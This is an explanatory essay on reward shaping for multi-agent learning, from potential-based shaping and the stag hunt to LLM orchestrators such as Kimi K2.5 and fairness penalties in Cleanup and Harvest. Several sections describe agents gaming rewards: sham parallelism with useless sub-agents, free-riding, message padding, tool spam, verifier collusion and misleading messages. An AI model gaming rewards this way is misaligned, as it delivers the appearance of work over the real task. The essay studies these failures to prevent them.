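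Many algorithms keep a table of estimated values, which usually starts at zero. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on learning as starting the table with the potentials already in it. This kind of shaping therefore gives an agent initial beliefs. A single agent that explores enough will eventually correct them, but in a team, one agent's initial beliefs affect what the others experience.

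### Several learners and several stable outcomes

In a team, an agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the theory uses a different standard, the Nash equilibrium, which is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. When the three robots split each site's value equally, their position worth 16 was an equilibrium, although the team could have earned 20.

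Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. If an agent's teammates keep their policies fixed, shaping lowers the agent's return by the potential of the starting state, whichever policy it follows. A change of policy that did not raise its return without shaping therefore does not raise it with shaping. The argument applies to each agent separately, so the agents can have different potentials, and some can have none.

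Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also proved the converse, that any shaping without the potential form changes an equilibrium in some game. To illustrate their construction, suppose the bonuses give an agent 4 more for a detour than for the direct route between the same two places. In a game where the direct route is worth 2 more without the bonuses, the agent should take it, but the bonuses make the detour better by 2.

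### A stag hunt

The stag hunt is a standard game with two equilibria. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both choose stag, they get 4 each. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who chooses stag alone gets 0.

A hunter who switches alone gets 3 instead of 4 if both were hunting the stag, and 0 instead of 3 if both were hunting hares. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, although both hunters do better with the stag. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to join in, since 4 × 0.75 = 3. Two learners that start by choosing at random hunt the stag much less often than that, so they can easily drift towards hares.

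Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 2 for catching a hare, perhaps to give beginners some early success. A hare is now worth 5, more than the 4 each agent gets for a shared stag. The cooperative equilibrium disappears, and both agents learn to hunt hares, for a payoff of 3 each, excluding the bonus. A bonus of only 0.5 keeps both equilibria, but the probability that the other agent hunts stag must then exceed 87.5%, rather than 75%, for hunting stag to be the better choice.

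The designer can instead use a potential by dividing the hunt into two steps. Each agent first walks to the stag's wood or the hares' field, then hunts what lives there. An agent's potential is 2 in the wood, and 0 everywhere else and at the end. Without discounting, each agent's rewards are as follows.

| | Walking there | Hunting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, with the other hunter | +2 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 |
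| Stag, alone | +2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
| Hare | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The totals are the original payoffs, so both equilibria remain. The extra feedback changes the order in which the agents try things. Walking to the wood brings an immediate +2, and at first the agents have not learned about the later deduction. Both are therefore more likely to go to the wood, meet there and discover that a shared stag earns 4. If they keep missing each other, they learn that a lone hunter ends up with 0, and the +2 no longer makes them more likely to go there. A potential on the hares' field would push them towards the worse equilibrium in the same way.

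Potential-based shaping preserves bad equilibria as well as good ones. A designer who is sure that hunting the stag is the right choice might want to make hunting hares worse whatever the other hunters do. A plain bonus of more than 3 for hunting the stag would do this, but potential-based shaping cannot. It also leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

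### How much the starting push matters

Devlin and Kudenko tested a similar game with two learning agents. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe result worth 9 or to a risky state, where the agents get 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. The researchers trained each version 100 times, for 100,000 episodes each time.

Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate and earn 10 in 72% of the runs. A potential that favoured the risky state and a match there raised this to 100%, while a misguided potential that favoured a mismatch reduced it to 0%. The misguided agents still did not learn to mismatch, because a mismatch is not an equilibrium, and instead took the safe reward of 9.

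The researchers also tried plain bonuses, including 10 for entering the risky state and 30 for a mismatch. A mismatch then earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 20 for a match and 9 for the safe option. These agents did learn to mismatch. The potential form therefore limited the loss from bad advice to one point, whereas the team lost 20 with the plain bonuses.

The misguided potential also made learning faster. Agents trained with it settled on the safe option after about 10,000 episodes, while the unshaped agents took 29,000 to settle. A designer who measured only convergence speed would have judged the misguided potential a success.

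The game is tiny, and its safe option is almost as good as its best one. In a game with an equilibrium far worse than the best one, the same theorem would allow a much larger loss.

### Combining potentials with difference rewards

In these examples the designer has to invent the potential. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) introduces a method that generates one automatically, called Counterfactual as Potential (CaP). It gives every agent the team reward and uses the team's score without agent i as that agent's potential.

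In longer tasks, an agent's early actions can affect the term that difference rewards subtract. CaP avoids this problem by using the counterfactual as a potential, which cancels over the episode whatever the agent did. It therefore preserves the equilibria of the team reward. To satisfy the condition on the final situation, the researchers moved every agent to the same extra state after each episode and subtracted its remaining potential from its reward.

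Their other method, DRiP, adds a hand-made potential to the difference reward:

reward = Dᵢ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This preserves the equilibria of the difference reward, which may differ from those of the team reward. Devlin and colleagues point out that difference rewards do not have the potential form, so they must change the equilibria in at least one task.

The first test of both methods used a larger variant of the bar problem. A hundred agents each choose one of five sections of a beach, and a section with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/7), which peaks at seven visitors. Placing 20 agents on each section gives a total of only about 5.7. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, for a total of about 10.3.

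When the agents made a single move, DRiP learned fastest and reached the highest score. Plain difference rewards came second, and DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than they did. But the potential used here gave each agent a bonus for going to a particular section, and together those sections formed the best arrangement. This practically gave the agents the answer. The speedup therefore shows how quickly agents can learn from good advice, but it doesn't show how much a designer with only a rough idea of the best arrangement could expect to gain.

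A potential that rewarded agents for choosing slightly overcrowded sections lowered the final score under both the team reward and the difference reward. Even so, agents that combined it with the difference reward reached final scores as high as those of agents that had the team reward and the best of the four potentials.

CaP needed no advice and beat the plain team reward. It did worse than the team reward with the hand-made potential when the agents had one move, but better when they had five. A potential that works well in one version of a task may not suit a slightly different version.

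In the second test, four agents explored a grid to observe four points of interest near its corners. The potential was an agent's distance from the centre, where they started. On a 100-by-100 grid, DRiP scored 196% more than difference rewards alone. This is more impressive than the beach result because the potential gave only a vague hint. However, difference rewards were a weak baseline on this grid, where plain local rewards beat them. DRiP still beat local rewards combined with the same potential.

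Devlin and colleagues recommend CaP when the guarantee matters and DRiP when performance matters more. Combining the two usually performed worse than difference rewards alone, because it gives agents the same information twice and adds noise.

### Phasing out the bonuses in Overcooked

Many designers use plain bonuses and remove them during training instead of relying on a theorem. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, a common example, two agents share a small kitchen, where they put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve the soup. The team gets a reward of 20 for each soup it delivers and nothing for the earlier steps. Untrained agents acting at random rarely complete the whole sequence, so researchers commonly add small rewards for useful steps and reduce them to zero as training goes on.

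Suppose adding an ingredient to a pot earns a reward of 3 at first. Halfway through the phase-out it earns 1.5, and at the end it earns nothing, so the agents finish by training on the reward for deliveries alone. Mao and colleagues reduced the weight on local rewards in the same way. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a general version called Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, which shrinks the added rewards so that by the end of training the best policy is the same as in the original task.

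Phasing out a bonus restores the right goal, but it does not undo what the agents have learned, so a temporary bonus can permanently change how a team behaves. Suppose the stag hunters get a bonus of 2 for hares until both reliably hunt them, and the designer then removes it. The stag equilibrium exists again, but neither hunter has a reason to switch, because each now gets 3 for hare and would get 0 for trying the stag alone.

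The speed of the phase-out also matters. If the bonuses disappear before the agents have delivered any soup, the only reward left is one they never receive. If the bonuses last too long, the agents have more time to learn tricks such as picking up the same dish repeatedly. A potential based on the soup's progress would avoid the second problem, because putting the dish back would subtract as much reward as picking it up had added.

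### Reward programs written by a language model

Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, had a language model write the extra rewards for Overcooked. Each candidate is a short program that computes a bonus for each agent from information about what has just happened in the kitchen. During training, each agent receives the team's reward for deliveries plus a fixed multiple of its own bonus. The programs do not have to use the potential form and the bonuses do not fade, so no theorem guarantees that they preserve the original task. Urgun and Gungor instead test each program and keep the ones that work.

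Before testing, every program must accept the right inputs, return one number per agent, give the same output for the same inputs, and keep working if some information is missing. The system also clips the bonuses to a fixed range. If a program crashes or contains a syntax error, the language model gets the error message and a limited number of attempts to fix the program. The shuttling robot's reward would pass all of these checks, because they don't test whether a bonus rewards the right behaviour.

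For each valid program, a new pair of agents trains from scratch with the same algorithm, settings and budget of 21 training iterations. This prevents a program from getting credit for skills the agents learned under another one. The researchers then score the pair on deliveries, ignoring the bonuses. The language model writes four programs, receives their results and writes four more.

The researchers used four kitchens. Cramped Room is a small shared space. In Forced Coordination, the agents have to pass items to each other. Coordination Ring has a circular corridor that is easy to block, and Asymmetric Advantages gives the agents different access to the equipment. The table shows the average number of deliveries in a 200-step episode for agents with no bonuses and for the best program of each round. It also shows invalid deliveries, which earn nothing.

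| Kitchen | Deliveries: no bonus | Round 1 | Round 2 | Invalid: no bonus | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 7.40 | 9.00 | 9.40 | 1.15 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Forced Coordination | 1.60 | 2.75 | 5.15 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.30 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.15 | 5.10 | 7.65 | 11.30 | 3.50 | 0.85 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 11.55 | 16.10 | 19.05 | 6.15 | 3.45 | 1.55 |

Deliveries rose in every kitchen, and the relative gains were largest in the two where agents most easily get stuck. The figure of 0.15 deliveries for agents without bonuses in Coordination Ring is probably a misprint for 0.65. Their average return was 13, which at 20 per soup means 0.65 deliveries, and the paper's description of a "nearly 12-fold" increase also fits 0.65.

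The results are good evidence that bonuses help when training is short and deliveries are rare. They are much weaker evidence that a language model designs bonuses well, because the baseline had no bonuses. Urgun and Gungor did not compare their programs with hand-made bonuses that fade during training, which a practitioner would otherwise use.

Choosing the best of several programs also favours lucky training runs. If luck alone gave returns a standard deviation of 20, the best of four equally good programs would score about 20 above their average. The size of this effect is unknown because the paper reports the spread between test episodes, not between repeated training runs. It could explain a fair part of the gain in Cramped Room, where the return rose from 148 to 188, but is unlikely to explain the rise from 13 to 153 in Coordination Ring.

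### Measuring coordination

The language model also received feedback on how the agents worked together. One measure was action coupling, the mutual information between the two agents' actions, scaled between 0 and 1. It measures how much knowing one agent's action helps to predict the other's. Action coupling rose from round to round in all four kitchens, which Urgun and Gungor interpret as better coordination.

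However, coupling is an ambiguous sign of teamwork. Two agents that step left and right in perfect unison would score 1 even if they never cooked anything, while two that divide the work sensibly and rarely need to react to each other could score close to 0. The rise in coupling is persuasive mainly because deliveries rose too.

To measure balance, the researchers added up each agent's bonuses over an episode and compared the totals. For two agents, the imbalance is the difference between the totals divided by their sum, ignoring signs. If one agent collects 30 and the other 10, the imbalance is 20/40 = 0.5. In Forced Coordination, where both agents must do their part, the imbalance fell substantially between rounds.

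The paper presents this as information about the distribution of work, but it measures only the distribution of bonuses. A program that gave both agents the same bonus whenever either of them filled a pot would have an imbalance of 0, even if one agent was lazy and left all the work to the other. A third measure, the correlation between the two agents' bonuses from step to step, has the same limitation. It rose in the other three kitchens, but it would also be perfect under that program, no matter who did the work.

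### Choosing programs by their results

The method chooses programs by deliveries alone, so it catches the most obvious failures. If a program rewards agents for picking up dishes and they do nothing else, they deliver no soup and the program loses. This is an advantage over choosing programs by the total reward that agents collect, which would favour whichever program gives out the largest rewards.

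A program can win even if agents partly exploit it. Suppose one program leads to eight deliveries although the agents waste a fifth of their time collecting bonuses, and another leads to seven with no waste. The first wins, and its flaw stays in the reward. Training longer with the winning program may make the flaw worse, because the bonuses never fade and the agents may not have found the best way to exploit them after only 21 iterations.

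Anything the delivery score leaves out also has no effect on which program is selected. In Cramped Room, the second round's winning program produced three times as many invalid deliveries as the first round's (0.75 against 0.25 per episode), but it won because it also produced slightly more valid ones. The extra invalid deliveries are harmless in a game that doesn't penalize mistakes. In a real kitchen, wasted food costs money, so the designer would have to include waste in the score, because testing on deliveries alone would not reveal it.

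## What happens when teamwork itself earns a bonus?

Urgun and Gungor measured how closely the actions of two simulated cooks were linked, but they chose their reward programs by the number of soups delivered. A designer could instead reward signs of teamwork, with a bonus for delegating a task, sending a message, changing what a teammate does or reaching agreement. These signs are easy to count and appear long before the final result, so the bonus gives early feedback, but agents can produce most of them without helping anyone.

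### Paying for the part that is easy to measure

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general problem in 1991. In many jobs, the employer can measure only some of the tasks. If the tasks compete for a worker's time and attention, tying more pay to the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, teachers paid according to test scores can neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. A fixed wage can then work better than performance pay, even if the tests accurately measure what they cover.

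Suppose an agent has ten steps to divide between sending messages and doing its own work, and the team's score is the number of messages multiplied by the number of work steps. Without a bonus, the agent does best with five of each, for a score of 25. With a bonus of 2 per message, it sends six messages and the team's score falls to 24. With a bonus of 6, it sends eight and the score falls to 16. With a bonus of 10, it sends ten messages and does no work, so the team scores zero.

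Designers of learning agents can usually measure the final result and include it in the reward, but this doesn't avoid the problem when success is rare. Early in training, the agents learn little from the result but earn the bonus every time they send a message, so they learn much as they would if the result were not measured.

A bonus can still help agents that cooperate too little. If the agent in the example starts by sending one message, the team scores only 9, and a temporary bonus could move the agent towards the best split.

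### An orchestrator that never delegates

Kimi K2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the best-documented case. It can act as an orchestrator, which splits a task into parts, creates a sub-agent for each and combines their results. The sub-agents work at the same time, so dividing the task well saves time. The paper *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a failure called serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself even though it could delegate.

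They attribute this to late, rare and unstable feedback from the sub-agents. An untrained orchestrator probably also divides tasks badly, so its early attempts at delegation do worse than working alone. Training then discourages delegation before the orchestrator has learned to delegate well. Sunehag and colleagues' lazy agent stopped practising for much the same reason.

The Kimi Team's solution was to add two bonuses to the reward for the result:

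r = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish

Here r_perf scores the final answer, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, and r_finish is the rate at which sub-agents complete their tasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the bonuses.

The reward includes a completion term because the delegation bonus alone encourages what the Kimi Team call "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator creates many sub-agents to collect the bonus without meaningfully dividing the task.

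The table shows how this could happen, with invented numbers. Both weights are 0.2, and r_perf is the chance of a correct answer.

| What the orchestrator does | r_perf | r_parallel | r_finish | Result only | With delegation bonus | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Delegates real work, badly | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
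| Works alone and creates sub-agents with impossible tasks | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Works alone and creates sub-agents with trivial tasks | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Delegates real work, well | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.18 |

When only the result is rewarded, a beginner gets more reward by working alone. The delegation bonus makes real delegation earn more than working alone, but sham delegation earns even more. The completion term puts real delegation ahead of handing out impossible tasks. It does not help against trivial tasks, such as asking a sub-agent to repeat a sentence, because these are the easiest to complete and the term does not check whether a task is worth doing.

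### Why the bonuses had to disappear

The Kimi Team reduced both weights to zero during training, so by the end the orchestrator learned only from the result. Neither bonus has the potential-based form that preserves the best policies, so keeping them could have permanently changed what the orchestrator learned to do. Without the bonuses, the trivial sub-agents in the table earn nothing extra and skilled delegation is clearly best. But an orchestrator that spent its training on trivial tasks might never learn to delegate well. The Kimi Team do not give the schedule for reducing the weights, so other developers cannot tell how long the bonuses need to last.

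Two other features of the training also favoured delegation. The training tasks involved wide searches, long documents and large batches of downloads, which a single agent could hardly finish within its limits on steps and tool calls. The instructions did not tell the model to delegate, but delegating made success more likely. The limits also counted critical steps instead of total steps. At each stage, the count includes the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent:

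critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose a job takes 60 steps. If the orchestrator uses one step to divide it equally between three sub-agents, the number of critical steps is 1 + 20 = 21. If one sub-agent gets 50 of the steps and the others get five each, the number is 51, so the measure favours a balanced division. Adding ten sub-agents that each waste two steps while the three useful ones work adds 20 steps of computation but leaves the balanced count at 21. Critical steps measure waiting time, so they do little to discourage this kind of waste.

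### Keeping the sub-agents frozen

The Kimi Team trained only the orchestrator. The sub-agents were frozen earlier versions of the model, and the team treated their replies as information from the environment. The team wanted to avoid two familiar problems with training agents together: it is hard to tell which agent deserves credit for a result, and each agent's teammates change as they learn. Training began with small sub-agents to save computation and moved to larger ones later.

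Freezing the sub-agents reduces the problem to training a single agent to use reliable helpers. But the sub-agents then cannot learn to write more useful reports or to ask about an unclear task. Kimi K2.5 therefore provides good evidence about learning to delegate, but little about whether similar bonuses would work if the whole team were learning.

### What the results show

The Kimi Team used three tests to compare the orchestrator and its sub-agents, which they call the swarm, with the same model working alone. BrowseComp covers difficult web research, WideSearch covers collecting many facts, and the third is the developer's own test.

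| Test | Single agent (%) | Swarm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given level of quality three to 4.5 times faster.

The BrowseComp gain is smaller against a stronger baseline. A single agent can run out of room for the text it has read, which counted as a failure in this test. When the single agent could discard old text and continue, it scored 74.9%, closing 14.3 points of the 17.8-point gap with the swarm. The swarm also had more resources. According to Kimi's announcement, the orchestrator was limited to 15 steps on this test, but each sub-agent could take up to 100.

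All of these comparisons are between a swarm and a single agent, not between swarms trained with different rewards, so they don't isolate the effect of the bonuses. The delegation bonus might have been essential to overcoming serial collapse, or the choice of training tasks and the limit on critical steps might have been enough without it.

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) tests a behavioural bonus separately, giving its orchestrator extra reward for using a variety of tools. Without the bonus, accuracy stopped improving early and settled at a lower level, because the model kept repeating a few familiar sequences of tool calls. The paper reports that the bonus did not lead to unnecessary calls, and credits a simultaneous efficiency reward. This supports using a bonus to encourage exploration, provided that another reward discourages wasted effort, but using a variety of tools is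 not the same as delegating.

An outside test of Kimi K2.5 suggests that a model can run many sub-agents without using them well. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same pool of sub-agents to orchestrate. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but it did not save more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Kimi K2.5's average accuracy was 32.8%, behind three of the other four open models and well behind GPT-5.4's 50.5%. It was the best open model on two of the three tasks that tested delegation most directly, though every model scored poorly on those two.

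One possible explanation is that the delegation bonus trained Kimi K2.5 to create too many sub-agents. The test cannot establish this, because it did not vary how the models were trained. It also prevented orchestrators from using tools or answering alone, so they had to delegate even when that was a bad idea.

### Other ways to look cooperative

Sham parallelism is one of five group failures listed in Zhang's May 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. Zhang writes that researchers have reported all five and directly measured at least two, but does not say which ones. The last column of the table therefore separates measurements from weaker evidence.

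| Failure | What the reward encourages | Proposed remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham parallelism | Creating sub-agents that do nothing useful | Reward completed tasks and count critical steps | The Kimi Team describe it but give no figures |
| Free-riding | Leaving the work to teammates that share the reward | Reward individual contributions | Measured in the Dr. MAMR experiments, where one agent's influence fell almost to zero |
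| Message padding | Writing longer messages to impress a judge | Reward the outcome of a debate, not its length | Zhang reports it in debates but gives no figures |
| Tool spam | Making unnecessary tool calls | Pay for tool use only if it helps the final result | Argued: Zhang cites remedies but no measurements |
| Verifier collusion | Satisfying a judge that shares the agents' faults | Train the judge on formal proofs or other hard checks | Zhang cites tests that can detect it but gives no figures |

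If the agents and the judge come from the same family of models, they can drift towards the same mistakes during training, and the judge's scores then become uninformative. This is called "verifier collusion", but the name is misleading because the agents and the judge do not have to agree to break any rules.

Zhang describes r_parallel as a reward for actually saving time compared with working alone, which an orchestrator could not earn by creating useless sub-agents. The Kimi Team call it an "instantiation reward", meaning a reward for creating sub-agents. Their description fits their account of sham parallelism much better.

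The survey also suggests that adding more kinds of reward gives agents more to exploit. If a reward has separate terms for the result, the intermediate steps, the use of tools and a judge's opinion, agents can exploit any of the four, and only the result term is tied to the real task. Zhang observes that reported gains over a method's own baseline tend to be smaller for methods with many extra rewards than for methods with few, but treats this only as a hypothesis because the studies used different tasks and baselines. Researchers set the weights by hand in all the mixed rewards in the survey.

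### Rewarding influence on a teammate

A safer bonus might reward an effect on a teammate instead of an activity. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents extra reward for changing what others did. Agent k's reward is

r = αe + βc

where e is its ordinary reward from the game, c is its influence, and α and β are weights. The influence is

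c = Σ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

The sum covers the other agents, j. The first term in the brackets gives the probabilities of j's possible actions, given what k did and the situation j sees. The second averages those probabilities over everything k might have done, weighted by how likely k was to do each. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.

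Suppose agent k moves or stays with equal probability. Agent j moves with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stays. On average, j moves with probability 0.5, so k's influence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If j acts the same way whatever k does, k's influence is 0.

Jaques and colleagues tested this in Cleanup and in Harvest, a game in which agents share a limited supply of apples. In both games, groups with the influence bonus eventually earned more in total than groups of ordinary agents or groups whose agents could see each other's actions but got no bonus. The extra information alone therefore does not explain the gain. In one Cleanup run, the agent with the bonus moved only when it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view.

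But the formula does not account for whether the influence helps. If a robot parks in a corridor and makes a teammate turn back with a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1, it gets the same 0.37 bonus as an agent that leads a teammate to an apple. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the same point, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus may not lead to cooperation in every task. Unlike the Kimi Team, they increased the bonus's weight during training, so it still applied at the end.

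They argue that the risk disappears when agents influence each other through messages. The listener learns how to act only from the game's rewards, so it can ignore unhelpful messages. In Cleanup, agents did best when their messages were trained on influence alone, with no direct reward for apples. Agents also tended to earn more when messages influenced them more.

The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the listener has already learned which messages to trust. A sender could mislead a listener that is still learning, or one that usually receives good advice. And in a social dilemma, a message that helps the listener may harm the group, for example if it helps the listener find and take the last apples.

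### Rewarding useful information

Chen, Lin and colleagues tie the bonus more closely to usefulness in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (October 2026). They train language models on a simple task where software can calculate how much each message helps. A team has to choose the option with the highest total rating. Each rating is −1, 0 or +1, and each agent sees only some of the ratings, so the agents have to share the ones they have and ask for the ones they need.

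The software works out how likely each agent should think the correct option is, given the ratings it has seen or heard. It then calculates the team's surprisal:

Φ = −Σ log₂ P(correct option | what agent i knows)

A message earns credit for reducing its listeners' surprisal. If it raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, each listener's surprisal falls by one bit, so the message earns two bits of credit. Repeating a rating everyone already knows earns no credit, and each statement carries a small penalty, which discourages padding.

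An agent could still earn credit by inventing a rating that happened to point to the right option. To prevent this, the software rewards only correct ratings that the agent has seen or heard. A lucky guess earns nothing, and a made-up rating brings a penalty. True ratings can temporarily make the correct option look worse, for example if it is poor in one respect. The software does not penalise agents for sharing these ratings, since that would teach them to withhold unfavourable information.

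A question earns credit for how much a truthful answer would reduce the team's surprisal. It must be about a rating that a teammate has and the asker did not start with. Agents earn a separate reward for choosing an option that their information supports and for adding up the ratings correctly. Without this reward, they might learn to share information but not to use it.

The researchers used their method, CoSIR, to train three small models, then tested them on seven other team tasks in ordinary language. All three models improved on every task, and CoSIR achieved the highest total score of the methods compared. Another method used the same training task but rewarded only the team's final result, so practice on that task does not fully explain CoSIR's gain. The agents trained with CoSIR also shared more of their private information and ignored their teammates less often. CoSIR combines several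 rewards and gives credit to particular parts of a message, so the comparison does not show which of these mattered most.

The software can calculate a message's value only because it has access to the full table and to what each agent has seen. This isn't possible for most real tasks, so Chen and colleagues' approach depends on agents learning good habits in a simple task and keeping them in harder ones. The seven transfer tests are therefore the most important part of their evidence.

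### When a teamwork bonus is defensible

A bonus is easiest to justify when agents avoid cooperating because they are still bad at it. In the invented orchestrator example, a beginner succeeds 50% of the time alone and 40% with delegation, so the bonus for delegating must exceed 0.1. If skilled delegation would not beat working alone, there is no reason to encourage it. A penalty for hiring too few agents, such as Avalon-M1's, needs the same justification.

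The size of the bonus also limits the damage it can do. If the bonuses in an episode are never negative and add up to at most B, the behaviour that maximises the result plus the bonuses can fall short of the best possible result by at most B, because no bonus could make up for a larger loss. In the orchestrator example, B is 0.4, so the bonuses could make up for losing as much as 40 percentage points of accuracy. That may be acceptable for a short time early in training, but not in the finished system. Reducing the bonuses to zero removes this incentive.

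A permanent bonus is easier to defend if it measures something useful, as CoSIR's does, and if the reward also penalizes wasted messages, tool calls and sub-agents. The designer should still train a comparison team without the bonus and judge both teams on the result alone. For delegation, the designer can also use SHARP's method of hiding one worker's output at a time to check whether the delegated work affected the answer.

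## How can rewards make self-interested agents cooperate, and keep cooperating when payoffs change?

A teamwork bonus works only if one designer sets every agent's reward. Agents that belong to different owners, or that each have their own payoff from the task, may face a social dilemma, in which each gains by defecting even though all would do better by cooperating. Training can still lead them to cooperate if it adds an incentive to each agent's own payoff. This can be a penalty for inequality or a peer incentive, which is a reward or penalty that one agent gives another. But an incentive large enough for one set of payoffs may be too small when the payoffs change.

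### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (for "temptation") and the cooperator gets S (for "sucker"). The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S. The table shows one agent's payoff in a version with T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
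|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = −1 | S = −3 |
| Defect | T = 0 | P = −2 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. If the other agent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 2p − 3 on average and defecting earns 2p − 2. Two independent learners therefore both shift towards defecting, and a better learning algorithm only makes them do so sooner. They end up with −2 each, although they would have earned −1 each if both had cooperated.

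An agent has two separate reasons to defect. It gains by exploiting a cooperator (greed, T > R), and it loses by cooperating with a defector (fear, P > S). Removing only the greed turns the game into a stag hunt, where mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

Playing many rounds can make cooperation worthwhile without any extra reward. If an agent's partner plays tit-for-tat, it cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent's return is −20 if it always cooperates and −38 if it always defects. But an agent can learn this only from a partner that already reciprocates, and agents that are just starting to learn do not. Tit-for-tat also requires knowing what the other agent did and which actions count as cooperation. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent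 reinforcement learning*, point out that only simple games meet these conditions.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Most real social dilemmas involve long sequences of actions, none of which is labelled "cooperate" or "defect". Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, studied games in which the most profitable behaviour over the next few steps harms the group later. Under their definition of these dilemmas, everyone must earn more if all cooperate than if all defect, but an agent must earn more by defecting than by cooperating when few of the others cooperate, when many do, or both.

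Cleanup rewards agents for picking apples but not for cleaning the river, which is some distance from the orchard. Apples grow more slowly when the river holds more waste, and each episode starts with so much waste that none grow until an agent cleans.

In Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving some apples unpicked rather than by doing work. An apple is more likely to regrow if there are other apples nearby. An empty spot with at least three apples close to it has a 5% chance of regrowing at each step, so regrowth takes 20 steps on average. With one apple nearby it takes 200, and with none the apple never regrows. Taking the last apple in a patch earns a reward of 1 immediately but leaves the patch bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

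To check that these games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues trained groups with different numbers of defectors and cooperators. In Cleanup they forced some agents to defect by removing their ability to clean, and in Harvest they forced some to cooperate by stopping them from picking apples where few were left. The resulting payoffs met the definition of a social dilemma in both games.

### Envy and guilt

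Hughes and colleagues adapted a model of fairness from economics. At each step, agent i learns from its own reward minus two penalties:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here N is the number of agents, and the sums cover all agents except i. The first penalty, which the researchers compare to envy, applies when others are ahead of agent i. The second, which they compare to guilt, applies when agent i is ahead of others. The e terms are smoothed rewards, which add each new reward to a fading total of earlier ones. Without smoothing, an agent that picked an apple one step before its neighbour would briefly seem much richer.

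The best results came from an envy weight of α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05. If one of five agents has a smoothed reward of 10 and the others have 2 each, the first agent loses 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 per step for guilt, and each of the others loses 5 × 8/4 = 10 for envy.

Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently and the group earned much more than ordinary learners. Cleaning is the quickest way for a guilty agent to reduce its penalty, because it produces apples for the others. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but it worked better than guilt in Harvest, where even one envious agent among five was enough. Agents in both games can fine each other, which takes 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's. An envious agent can use a fine to remove another agent's lead, which discourages overpicking.

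Hughes and colleagues also tested delayed penalties. In Cleanup, delayed guilt no longer helped, and in Harvest, envy led to effective policing only if the penalty arrived at the moment of overpicking. This is good evidence that the timing of the extra reward mattered, because the kind of penalty stayed the same. Greedy behaviour brings reward immediately and does its damage later, so with an early penalty the agent doesn't have to learn that the behaviour caused the damage.

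Envy and guilt both have drawbacks. Each fine destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples, and the Harvest groups lost a large part of their earnings to fines. In a separate two-player test, envious agents pressed a button that removed the richer player's uncollected apples, although they gained nothing. Guilty agents are easy to exploit, and the Cleanup result depended on most of the group being guilty.

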